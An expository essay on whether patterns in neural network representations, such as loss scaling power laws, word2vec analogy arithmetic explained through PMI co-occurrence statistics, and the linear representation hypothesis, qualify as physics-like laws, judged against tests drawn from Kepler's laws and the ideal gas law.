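# The search for physics-like general laws of neural network representations

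## What would make a regularity in neural networks a law

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Such networks translate text, recognise images and run chatbots. Nobody writes the parameters by hand, so to learn how a trained network works, researchers have to study it much as they would a natural object. They have found patterns that recur across networks with different sizes, designs and training data. Some researchers hope that a few of these patterns will turn out to be general laws, like the one that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of any gas. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the evidence for each pattern and on what counts as a law.

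### Representations, features and loss

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, sums the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the list are called activations, and the units that carry them are called neurons. The whole list that a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and the list's length, written m, is the layer's width. The list is also a vector, an arrow in a space of m dimensions, so questions about representation can be studied as questions about geometry, such as which inputs land close together and which property of the input changes as one moves in a particular direction.

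A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers disagree about the exact definition. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines features as combinations of neurons that match concepts people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define them as the relevant variables in the network's computation, whatever those are. They compare features to subatomic particles because features generally don't coincide with neurons or parameters, so researchers have to posit them and then discover them. If a feature has to match a human concept, the number of features in a network depends partly on which concepts people have, and a law about features would partly describe people as well as networks.

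Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the representations of the first. It takes in a representation, computes a strength for each direction in a list (usually much longer than m), sets most of the strengths to zero, and adds up the remaining directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the directions until the sum comes close to the original representation. The learned list is the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. A researcher then looks at the inputs on which a latent is strongly active and tries to name what they share. For example, a latent that is active on French passages and little else is a candidate for the feature "this text is in French". The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the concern that a person has to label the latents and that it is unclear whether the extracted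 features are the true ones. A regularity in dictionaries could therefore come from the SAE rather than from the network being studied.

Training itself is a loop, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe step by step. The model starts with random parameters and makes predictions. A loss function turns its errors into a single number, the loss, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower that number, over and over. In gradient descent, the standard algorithm, one step is

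θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a factor that sets the size of the step. A language model's task is to predict the next word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Training loss is this number on the training examples. Because a model can lower it by memorising, researchers judge the finished model by its test loss, on examples that they held back.

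### Power laws and Zipf's law

Two quantities follow a power law when one varies as a fixed power of the other: y = a·x^k, where k is the exponent. The area of a square follows a power law in its side length, with exponent 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope k. The numbers below follow y = 10·x^(−0.5).

| x | y | log x | log y |
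|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4 | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 6 | −2 |

The points crowd against the axes on the original scale. On logarithmic axes, they fall 1 unit for every 2 units to the right, so they lie on a straight line with slope −0.5. A quantity that halved with every fixed addition to x would curve downward on the same axes.

Most of the practical information is in the exponent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 for test loss against compute (a measure that combines the amount of training data with the number of parameters) across tasks in vision, language and audio. Halving the loss takes about 7 times the compute at an exponent of −0.35 and about 20,000 times at −0.07.

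The best-known power law in language is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank, giving an exponent of about −1. If the most common word makes up 6 per cent of a text, the second makes up about 3 per cent, the third 2 per cent and the hundredth 0.06 per cent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that the pattern holds over many natural and artificial languages. They count it among the statistical properties of data that partly explain why a single learning algorithm works on seemingly unrelated datasets. Zipf's law is a property of text that is present before any network is trained on it.

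A line with this slope is weak evidence about what produced it, because random typing produces nearly the same line. Suppose someone hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random. There are 26 times as many possible four-letter words as three-letter words, and each four-letter word is 27 times rarer than each three-letter word. Frequency therefore falls in steps, by a factor of 27 whenever rank grows by a factor of about 26. This approximates a power law with exponent −log 27 / log 26, or about −1.01, which is close to Zipf's law.

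### Five tests, from planets and gases

According to *Is AI Physical*, a LessWrong essay, Ptolemy's epicycles (circles that turn on other circles) predicted planetary motion as well as Kepler's laws did, but only Kepler's picture stayed consistent with physics once physics included Newtonian gravity. Kepler's third law, from 1619, is a power law: a planet's orbital period varies as its mean distance from the sun to the power 1.5. Kepler found it from observations and could not derive it. Comparing it with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT (pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times the temperature), suggests five tests for telling a law from a fit: stated scope, survival under intervention, prediction of unseen cases, derivation from something deeper, and known limits.

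A law's scope is the set of systems and quantities it covers. The gas law covers gases in equilibrium that are thin enough that their molecules hardly affect one another. For loss, Simon and colleagues state that within one architectural family (networks that share a layout of layers), the final test loss follows a power law in compute, data and network size. A curve fitted to results from one laboratory's models has no scope until someone specifies what it covers and checks that it holds there.

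The philosopher James Woodward considers a generalisation law-like to the degree that it stays true when someone intervenes to change things. Falling barometer readings regularly precede storms, but smashing every barometer would not prevent a storm. By contrast, if someone heats a balloon from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant pressure, its volume grows by a tenth, as the gas law requires. With neural networks, one can also intervene on the data. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) points out that artificial datasets with a different covariance (how the entries vary together) produce very different scaling laws. On random Gaussian data, models converge as the square root. The scaling exponent therefore cannot be a constant of neural networks in general. A law of scaling would have to include the data among its variables, as the gas law includes temperature.

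When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, Kepler's third law could already be used to predict the length of its year from its distance from the sun. Uranus is 19.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and 19.2 to the power 1.5 is 84, the length of its year in earth years. To support predictions like this, a regularity must be able to fail. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the scaling of test loss meets this requirement, because the loss could flatten as compute grows, which would make the law false. They deny the same status to the stronger hypothesis that new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow, because it does not specify which abilities or when. Engineers already rely on the weaker hypothesis about test loss when they fit the curve on small models and use it to choose the size and the amount of data for large ones.

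Laws are often derived only after they have been observed. Simon and colleagues list laws due to Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others that began as empirical regularities and were explained more deeply later. The ideal gas law follows from statistical mechanics in the limit of infinitely many particles, but it also accurately describes real gases, which have finitely many. A derivation also shows which details matter, which further measurements cannot fully settle. Derivation is the weakest point for neural networks, because no framework yet robustly predicts the scaling exponents in realistic settings from the properties of the dataset and the architecture.

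A law's derivation usually also shows where the law stops holding. The ideal gas law fails in dense or very cold gases, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter, and Kepler's laws are slightly wrong because the planets also pull on one another. Simon and colleagues want equally explicit limits for "learning mechanics", their name for a future first-principles theory of training, and they expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

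The five tests are not equally important. Kepler's third law had no derivation until Newton published one in 1687, but astronomers were right to rely on it before then.

### Phenomenological laws and laws with exceptions

A law that describes how quantities relate without describing the mechanism behind the relation is often called phenomenological. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) sorts these laws by what they can explain. Some describe mere correlations. For example, low tide regularly comes before high tide without causing it, and the position of the moon accounts for both. The gas law is phenomenological only because it follows from more fundamental laws, and its variables include causes. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the gas law and the rise in temperature explain the popping. We can also use them to work out what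 would have happened if she had heated it less.

The gas law cannot explain why gases obey it. That explanation requires an account of their molecules. Siegel and Craver compare answering this kind of question with a purely descriptive model to claiming that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". A better model has to reveal at least part of the underlying mechanism. Similarly, in neural networks, a power law between loss and width can explain why a team got a lower loss after doubling the width of its model, provided that the width made the difference. It doesn't explain why the loss falls as a power of the width.

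Both Kepler's laws and the gas law have exceptions, and philosophers of science have argued that exceptions don't disqualify a law. Sayahpour's *On Laws between Contexts* summarises two of their arguments. Nancy Cartwright holds that regularities come from "nomological machines", stable arrangements of components in a stable environment, so we should expect a regularity only where such an arrangement exists. Sandra Mitchell thinks the problem lies in how philosophers write laws. A statement of the form "All A are B" is either true or false, but real generalisations vary in how stable they are and how much they depend on circumstances. A trained network fits Cartwright's description rather well, since engineers choose its architecture, data and learning rule and then hold them fixed.

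Sayahpour finds these accounts incomplete in a respect that bears on networks. Okun's law, in economics, ties changes in unemployment to changes in output, and it holds across 71 economies that produce it in different ways: firms in the United States lay workers off and rehire them, while German firms cut hours. Woodward's criterion applies within one system. It does not settle when two systems with different workings count as instances of the same law. One can reply that all the economies share a mechanism under a sufficiently abstract description, but then somebody has to justify that level of abstraction over a broader or narrower one. Anyone who proposes a single law for two differently built networks faces the same demand. (Physicists meet it with universality classes, groups of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents.)

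If lawfulness comes in degrees, a pattern in neural networks can do well on some of the five tests and badly on others, so it is useful to report how it does on each.

### Why researchers expect laws in networks

One reason for optimism is that a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and researchers can measure every weight and activation, whereas a biologist has to infer the equations that govern a cell. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, concludes that the physics of AI is technically a simpler game than physics, because the system is closed and researchers know its smallest parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree about the access but are more cautious, because researchers still do not understand networks despite being able to observe them exactly and intervene at any point. This suggests that the obstacle was not incomplete knowledge of the parts.

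*Moving boundaries* (Bialek, 2024) also recounts a precedent from physics. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of N neurons, each either active or inactive, that stores patterns as the low points of an energy landscape. The network recalls a memory by moving downhill to the nearest low point. Hopfield estimated that this works for up to about 0.15N patterns. Physicists then applied the statistical mechanics of disordered systems and found a sharp transition at a critical ratio of patterns to neurons. Below that ratio the network settles close to a stored pattern, and above it the final state resembles none of them. The result has a defined scope (random patterns, symmetric connections, very large N), a derivation and a known limit. However, Hopfield's network is very different from a modern language model, and its connections are set by a formula rather than by gradient descent.

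Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the internal parts that produce a network's behaviour, have a more practical motive for seeking general laws. Their methods can yield millions of features, and much of their work rests on assumptions that a general theory could confirm or correct, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still debating how far to push the comparison with physics. Part of the debate drew on a contrast made by the physicist William Bialek. *Interpretability through two lenses* quotes his *Emergence of Brains* (2025), which describes physics as, in part, "a search for principles that are simple and universal" and biology as "a celebration of the complexity and diversity of life". The essay counts cataloguing features as biology and argues for more work on the physics side, in the hope of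 finding something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. Simon and colleagues divide the field in the same way and expect the two halves to help each other. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra prefers evolutionary biology as a model. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she adapted a famous line about evolution and said that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the version of gradient descent used to train most networks. On this view, the history of a network's training explains what researchers find in the trained network.

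A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, the failure happens at a fine level of detail, and a single quantity averaged over millions of parameters will miss it. The objection seems right, but it limits how useful such laws would be more than it counts against their existence.

Bialek used the contrast more hopefully than the division of labour built on it suggests. In *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, Bialek (2015) acknowledges that many people take the diversity of life as evidence that theory in the physicist's sense is impossible in biology, but argues against them. His counterexample to the idea that biology is irreducibly messy is the eye, which can count single photons. In *Moving boundaries* he adds that a theory may have to ignore details at first, but succeeds when it ends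 up organising them.

By that standard the study of networks is at an early stage. *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, another of Liu's essays, compares it to astronomy under Tycho Brahe, who recorded the observations from which Kepler worked. The main candidates for a law are these:

- Vector arithmetic: adding and subtracting word vectors solves analogies, so that king − man + woman lands near queen.
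- Linear representation: a network stores a feature as a direction, and the length along it gives the feature's strength.
- Superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly.
- Width scaling: loss falls as a power of the width m.
- Feature frequencies: a few features are very common and most are rare, in proportions that follow a power law.
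- Dictionary scaling: the error of a sparse autoencoder falls as a power law as its dictionary grows.
- Cross-model universality: independently trained networks learn the same features or the same geometry.

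## Word analogies as vector arithmetic

Researchers understand vector arithmetic on words better than any other candidate law. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of m numbers that represents a word, where m, the width, is usually a few hundred. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that the vector king − man + woman is closest to the vector for queen. The vectors came from a network trained to predict words, with no training on analogies. Researchers can now derive much of this behaviour from counts of how often words appear near each other. They have also found that the standard test makes the arithmetic look more exact than it is.

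### Training and testing word vectors

Most of the later work uses word2vec, the name for two training methods from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). In the continuous bag-of-words method, a very simple network predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four words after it. In the skip-gram method, the network predicts the words around a given word, up to ten positions on either side. The program picks the window size at random each time, so close neighbours enter the training more often than distant ones.

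Picking the right neighbour out of a large vocabulary is expensive, so the usual version of skip-gram replaces that task with a yes-or-no question: is this a real pair from the text or a random one? Each word has two vectors, w for its appearances as the central word and c for its appearances as a neighbour. The score of a pair is the inner product w·c, which one gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. For every real pair, the program also draws k random words c′ to make false pairs, and gradient descent lowers the loss

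−log σ(w·c) − Σ log σ(−w·c′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Skip-gram with negative sampling raises the scores of real word-context pairs and lowers those of random pairs. Two words that appear in the same contexts end up with similar vectors because training moves both toward the same context vectors.

An analogy question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" The solver uses the words' vectors to compute a* − a + b and returns the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions, 8,869 about meaning (capitals, currencies, family relations) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it is exactly the expected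 word, so synonyms count as errors.

Skip-gram, with 640-dimensional vectors trained on 320 million words, correctly answered 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar. Vectors from an older recurrent language model scored 9 and 36 per cent. On the smaller, purely grammatical test that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used, skip-gram scored 56 per cent and the recurrent model 35. The vocabulary had 82,000 words, so random guessing would score close to zero.

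### What the test rewards

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they exclude the question's own words from the search. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them. The nearest word to a* − a + b was then b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. In the famous example b is king, so without the exclusion, king − man + woman would typically be nearest to king.

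Related words already lie close together. If a and a* are neighbours, the offset a* − a is short, and adding it to b hardly moves b. If the solver is not allowed to answer b, it returns a word near b, and for many relations the right answer is the word nearest to b. A solver could get from apple to apples this way even if the vectors had no consistent singular-to-plural direction.

To find out how much of the score came from this, Linzen tried solvers that ignore part of the question. The full offset method got 60 per cent overall. Returning the nearest neighbour of b, ignoring a and a*, got about 24 per cent, and using a* and b but ignoring a got about 31. On plurals, the nearest neighbour alone got 70 per cent, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45. If the offset is consistent, reversing the questions should not change accuracy, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average.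 For American cities it fell from 69 to 17 per cent, partly because many cities share a state. The vectors built with a window of only two words on each side had the lowest overall score but the largest gain over the simple solvers, so they gave the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, go further and reject the offset as a benchmark and as a model of how vectors encode linguistic relations. They found the same dependence on similarity in two other solvers that outperform the plain offset. Accuracy also depends heavily on the relation. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, got 95.4 per cent on the capitals of well-known countries but 9.2 per cent on currencies.

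Even so, the offset method beat the simple solvers in all 14 of Linzen's categories, so the offset does carry information. Fournier and colleagues (2020) compared offsets directly, without searching for the nearest word. Offsets for the same relation were more parallel than expected by chance, but they were generally closer to perpendicular than to parallel. A theory of word analogies therefore has to explain both why these offsets share a component and why that component is often small.

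### Pointwise mutual information

The explanations start from co-occurrence statistics. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a corpus, and P(i,j) the proportion of all pairs of nearby words that consist of i and j. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair is

PMI(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ].

The denominator is the proportion we would expect if words were paired at random. If two words each make up a thousandth of the text, we would expect them to form one pair in a million by chance. If they actually form four pairs in a million, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A pair that occurs as often as expected by chance has a PMI of zero, and a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity.

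In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling approximates a table of these values. The argument is short. Over the whole corpus, the pair (i,j) turns up as a real pair in proportion to P(i,j), and as a random pair in proportion to k·P(i)·P(j). If x is the pair's score, the part of the loss that depends on x is

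−P(i,j)·log σ(x) − k·P(i)·P(j)·log σ(−x).

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives P(i,j)·σ(−x) = k·P(i)·P(j)·σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, the best score is

x = PMI(i,j) − log k.

Training skip-gram therefore means searching for two sets of vectors whose inner products reproduce the PMI table, shifted by a constant. This is matrix factorization, and it connects the network's representation to word co-occurrence counts, which can be collected without a network.

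PMI also makes it clear when an analogy should work. Pennington, Socher and Manning, who developed a rival method called GloVe, conjectured that king is to queen as man is to woman when, for every word w in the vocabulary,

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) = p(w | man) / p(w | woman).

The conjecture is that king − queen equals man − woman when the ratio p(w|king)/p(w|queen) equals p(w|man)/p(w|woman) for every word w. For "he", both ratios should be above one by the same factor. "Throne" is common near both king and queen and rare near both man and woman, so both ratios should be close to one. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved the conjecture for skip-gram vectors that exactly reproduce the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). The logarithm of the first ratio is PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen), which is the inner product of w's context vector with the offset king − queen. The logarithm of the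 second is the inner product of the same context vector with man − woman. If these inner products are equal for every w, and the context vectors span the space, the two offsets must be the same vector.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give conditions on the four words themselves, using a shifted quantity, csPMI(x,y) = PMI(x,y) + log p(x,y). They show that the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. The four words of an analogy form a parallelogram when both pairs have the same csPMI, the two starting words have the same csPMI as the two end words, and all four points lie in one plane. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the vectors reproduce the table without error, that every word has the same chance of appearing near another copy of itself, and that each word's context vector is a scaled copy of its word vector. On Wikipedia, the predicted relationship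 between distance and csPMI held with a correlation of about 0.5. Accuracy was also higher for relations whose pairs varied less in csPMI (correlation −0.70).

These are correct translations of geometry into statistics, but they don't answer the main question, which is why English should come close to satisfying the ratio condition across tens of thousands of words at once.

### Two attributes and four words

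Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason. They borrow from psychology the idea that a word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not, female or male, noun or adjective. They then assume that each attribute influences the surrounding words independently of the others. The smallest case in which an analogy is possible has two attributes, royalty and gender, each with the value −1 or +1:

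- man (−1, −1)
- woman (−1, +1)
- king (+1, −1)
- queen (+1, +1)

Let M(i,j) = P(i,j)/(P(i)·P(j)), so that PMI is the logarithm of M. An attribute of strength s multiplies M by 1 + s when two words agree on it and by 1 − s when they differ. Take a strength of 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, chosen only for illustration. Man and woman agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their entry is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The full table is:

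| M | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The table consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, each of them the gender table multiplied by one entry of the royalty table. This is a Kronecker product, and it has a convenient property. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are products of the eigenvectors of its parts. Here there are four:

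| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The best word vectors with m dimensions use the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one for each coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue. With m = 2, the vectors contain only the constant and royalty, so man and woman coincide, king and queen coincide, and the analogy has no unique answer. With m = 3, they are:

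- man (1, −0.71, −0.45)
- woman (1, −0.71, 0.45)
- king (1, 0.71, −0.45)
- queen (1, 0.71, 0.45)

King − man + woman is then (1, 0.71, 0.45), which is exactly queen.

Adding a fourth dimension breaks the analogy. The last eigenvector gives man and queen a coordinate of 0.32, and woman and king a coordinate of −0.32. The sum's fourth coordinate is now −0.95, compared with 0.32 for queen. The sum is 1.26 from queen but only 1.10 from king, so a search that allowed every word would return king, much as Linzen's searches did.

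Taking logarithms removes the problem. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each entry of log M is a royalty term plus a gender term. The product eigenvector then has an eigenvalue of log 1.8 − log 1.2 − log 0.6 + log 0.4, which is zero. No part of the table now depends on royalty and gender jointly, so the arithmetic is exact for any strengths of the royalty and gender effects.

Korchinski and colleagues prove the same results for any number of attributes d, which gives a vocabulary of 2^d words. For M, the analogy is nearly exact only if the attributes are weak, similar in strength and number at least m − 1. For PMI, the table has at most d + 1 eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, all linear in the attributes apart from a constant. This explains why embeddings built from PMI solve analogies better in practice than those built from M. On Wikipedia, with 10,000 words, PMI again did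 better, and its accuracy levelled off as m grew. The model also explains the order in which relations become solvable, since each added eigenvector can separate one more attribute.

An earlier theory by Arora and colleagues assumed that word vectors spread evenly in every direction, which would make all the important eigenvalues equal. But Korchinski and colleagues measured the eigenvalues on Wikipedia and found that they vary widely, as one would expect if some attributes matter much more than others.

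### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

No real vocabulary has a word for every combination of attributes, and every real corpus has sampling error. Korchinski and colleagues therefore introduced several kinds of imperfection into their model to test whether the vector arithmetic still worked.

They first multiplied every co-occurrence count by a random factor. With PMI, accuracy stayed excellent even when the noise in the logarithm was about as large as the entries themselves, because independent errors mostly cancel. The eigenvalues created by the errors grow as the square root of the number of words, while those of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words. Noise eventually dominates if the embedding dimension m is large, because each dimension beyond the attributes adds an eigenvector that contains only error.

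They then kept a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 possible words from 12 attributes, which deletes about 98 per cent of the table, and added some noise. The arithmetic still worked once m reached 12. In general, it needs many more words than attributes. However, real vocabularies are not a random sample of the possible combinations. English, for example, has words for a young horse and a young dog but uses a phrase for most other young animals of a particular colour or size. The experiment shows that random gaps are harmless, which is an easier case than the gaps in a real vocabulary.

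In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found that analogies still work after every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as king and queen, is removed from the corpus. The model predicts this. With 256 words, the pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of the table's 65,536 entries. The remaining entries still record the gender of king in how often it appears near every other male and female word. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the matching pairs from the Wikipedia table, one relation at a time, accuracy hardly changed.

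This kind of intervention can distinguish a law from a coincidence, and the result counts against one explanation of the failures. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the poor result on currencies to how rarely a country and its currency appear together in Wikipedia, typically only 19 times, compared with more than 3,400 for a well-known country and its capital. But if analogies still work when the pair never appears together, a low count for the pair cannot fully explain the failures. It seems more likely that words such as "kwanza" are rare overall, which makes their counts with every other word unreliable. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

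### What gradient descent learns, and when

Levy and Goldberg's result describes the scores that skip-gram would reach if its vectors had enough dimensions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million entries in its PMI table, and vectors with 200 dimensions can only approximate them. Training finds a different approximation from the closest one in the least-squares sense, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition computes directly. Levy and Goldberg already noticed that vectors from singular value decomposition did worse than skip-gram on analogies, and suspected that skip-gram's heavier weighting of frequent pairs was responsible.

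Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found out what training approximates by altering the problem until they could solve it. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that matches it closely when the scores are small, gave each word a single vector instead of two, and chose weights that stop frequent pairs from dominating. Under these changes, minimising the loss is the same as making the inner products match, in the least-squares sense, the table

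M*(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)·P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)·P(j)].

M* is the relative excess of a pair over chance, and it stays close to PMI for most pairs. A pair that is four times as common as chance has an M* of 1.2 and a PMI of 1.39. A pair that never occurs has an M* of −2, though, where PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to PMI wastes most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur. (Korchinski and colleagues avoided this by adding 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm.)

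The best vectors with m dimensions then come from the top m eigenvectors of M*, and Karkada and colleagues also worked out how training reaches them. From very small starting values, each eigenvector's contribution stays negligible, rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off, without affecting the others. The rise comes at about the time

τ = (1/λ)·ln(λ/s²),

where λ is the eigenvalue and s² the contribution's starting size. If s² is one millionth, an eigenvector with λ = 10 appears at time 1.6 and one with λ = 5 at time 3.1. The network thus learns one direction after another, strongest first, and stopping early has the same effect as choosing a smaller m. The proof is complete for vectors that start out aligned with the eigenvectors. For random starting values, the derivation drops some small terms that the team has not yet bounded rigorously.

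To test the theory, they trained word2vec and their simplified version of it on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and m = 200. They also factorized three tables without training a network.

| Method | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| simplified word2vec, trained by gradient descent | 65.1% |
| direct factorization of M* | 66.3% |
| direct factorization of PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
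| direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% |

The learned directions also matched. In both trained models, the top three corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia, and word2vec's singular values grew in roughly the predicted steps. This result comes closest to a first-principles theory of word analogies because it derives the vectors from the corpus and the learning rule. However, the theory covers a close relative of word2vec, and its agreement with word2vec itself was found by experiment.

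### The theorem and the artefact

If attributes independently affect which words appear near a given word, the PMI table contains exact parallelograms, and any method that recovers its leading eigenvectors will reproduce them. This conditional claim is the part that deserves to be called a theorem. No neural network is necessary, as the 66.3 per cent from direct factorization confirms. How closely a corpus satisfies the condition is an empirical question, and none satisfies it fully. Korchinski and colleagues point out that the words near "bank", for example, reflect several meanings, and that some attributes belong to hierarchies and so cannot vary independently. M* is also a nonlinear function of PMI, so parallelograms that are exact in one table are only approximate in the other.

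Karkada and colleagues measured this approximation using the offsets of about 30 word pairs in the same relation, such as went − going. They found that the offsets behave like one shared vector plus random noise. The shared vector is built from a few strong eigenvectors, several of which concern history or change over time. As m grows, the word vectors first gain more of the shared part and later gain mostly noise. This fits Fournier's weakly parallel offsets and explains them, because most dimensions of a word vector have nothing to do with a given relation.

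The apparent precision is an artefact. In the same experiments, the angle between the computed point and the correct word widened sharply as m increased, while accuracy often stayed high. All the words move further apart in a larger space, so the correct word can remain the nearest permitted answer even when the computed point misses it by a wide margin. The usual test also excludes the question words as answers, so a badly distorted parallelogram can still score highly. Korchinski and colleagues define accuracy without that exclusion, so their synthetic model's perfect scores are better evidence of real parallelograms than the same scores on the usual test would be.

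Pairs of words that differ in one attribute have offsets with a common component, whose size depends on the co-occurrence statistics. This is a weaker claim than "king − man + woman = queen", which is false as an equation about trained vectors. Often, "queen" is not even the word nearest to the result. The weaker claim can be derived, and it still holds when the pairs themselves are deleted. It fails in predictable cases, such as for rare words and very large m.

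The argument for word vectors has a narrow scope because word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Modern language models compute a new representation each time a word appears, using attention, which mixes in information from the surrounding words. *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (2023) extends the argument to one form of attention and finds that the same linear analogies can appear, but only under much stronger assumptions. The evidence that large models also store concepts as directions is therefore mostly experimental.

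## The claim that models represent concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea behind word-vector arithmetic to everything a network represents. Elhage and colleagues (2022) popularized it with the wording that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many papers justify a tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, by assuming the hypothesis without testing it.

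The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some of them that way. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". A law would have to fall between the two and specify which features become directions, in which networks and under what conditions.

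### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for a model's final layer. There the model has a representation λ(x) of the text so far, x, and an output vector γ(y) for every word y. Each word's score is the inner product λ(x)·γ(y). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

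P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)).

Park and colleagues found three meanings of "linear representation" in earlier work:

- Subspace: the differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all point the same way, so they lie on one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, gives the log-odds that the concept is present.
- Intervention: adding a fixed steering vector to the representation changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

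The subspace sense implies the measurement sense. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the softmax denominators cancel, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the difference vectors for all male–female word pairs point in the same direction, that direction works as a gender probe for every pair.

Changing a concept generally takes a different vector from the one used to read it. Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and the output vectors king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The gender direction, used to read gender, is (1, 0), and the English–French direction is (1, 1). The context vector λ = (0, −1) gives both English words a score of 0 and both French words a score of −1. Adding the gender direction to λ raises queen to 1, but it also raises roi to 0, which makes roi as probable as king. To change gender without changing the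 language, a steering vector has to be perpendicular to the language direction. Adding (1, −1), which meets this condition, raises queen to 1 and keeps roi at −1.

### Cosine similarity and the choice of coordinates

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the toy model, the cosine similarity between the gender and language directions is 0.71, which seems to show that the model represents the two concepts as related.

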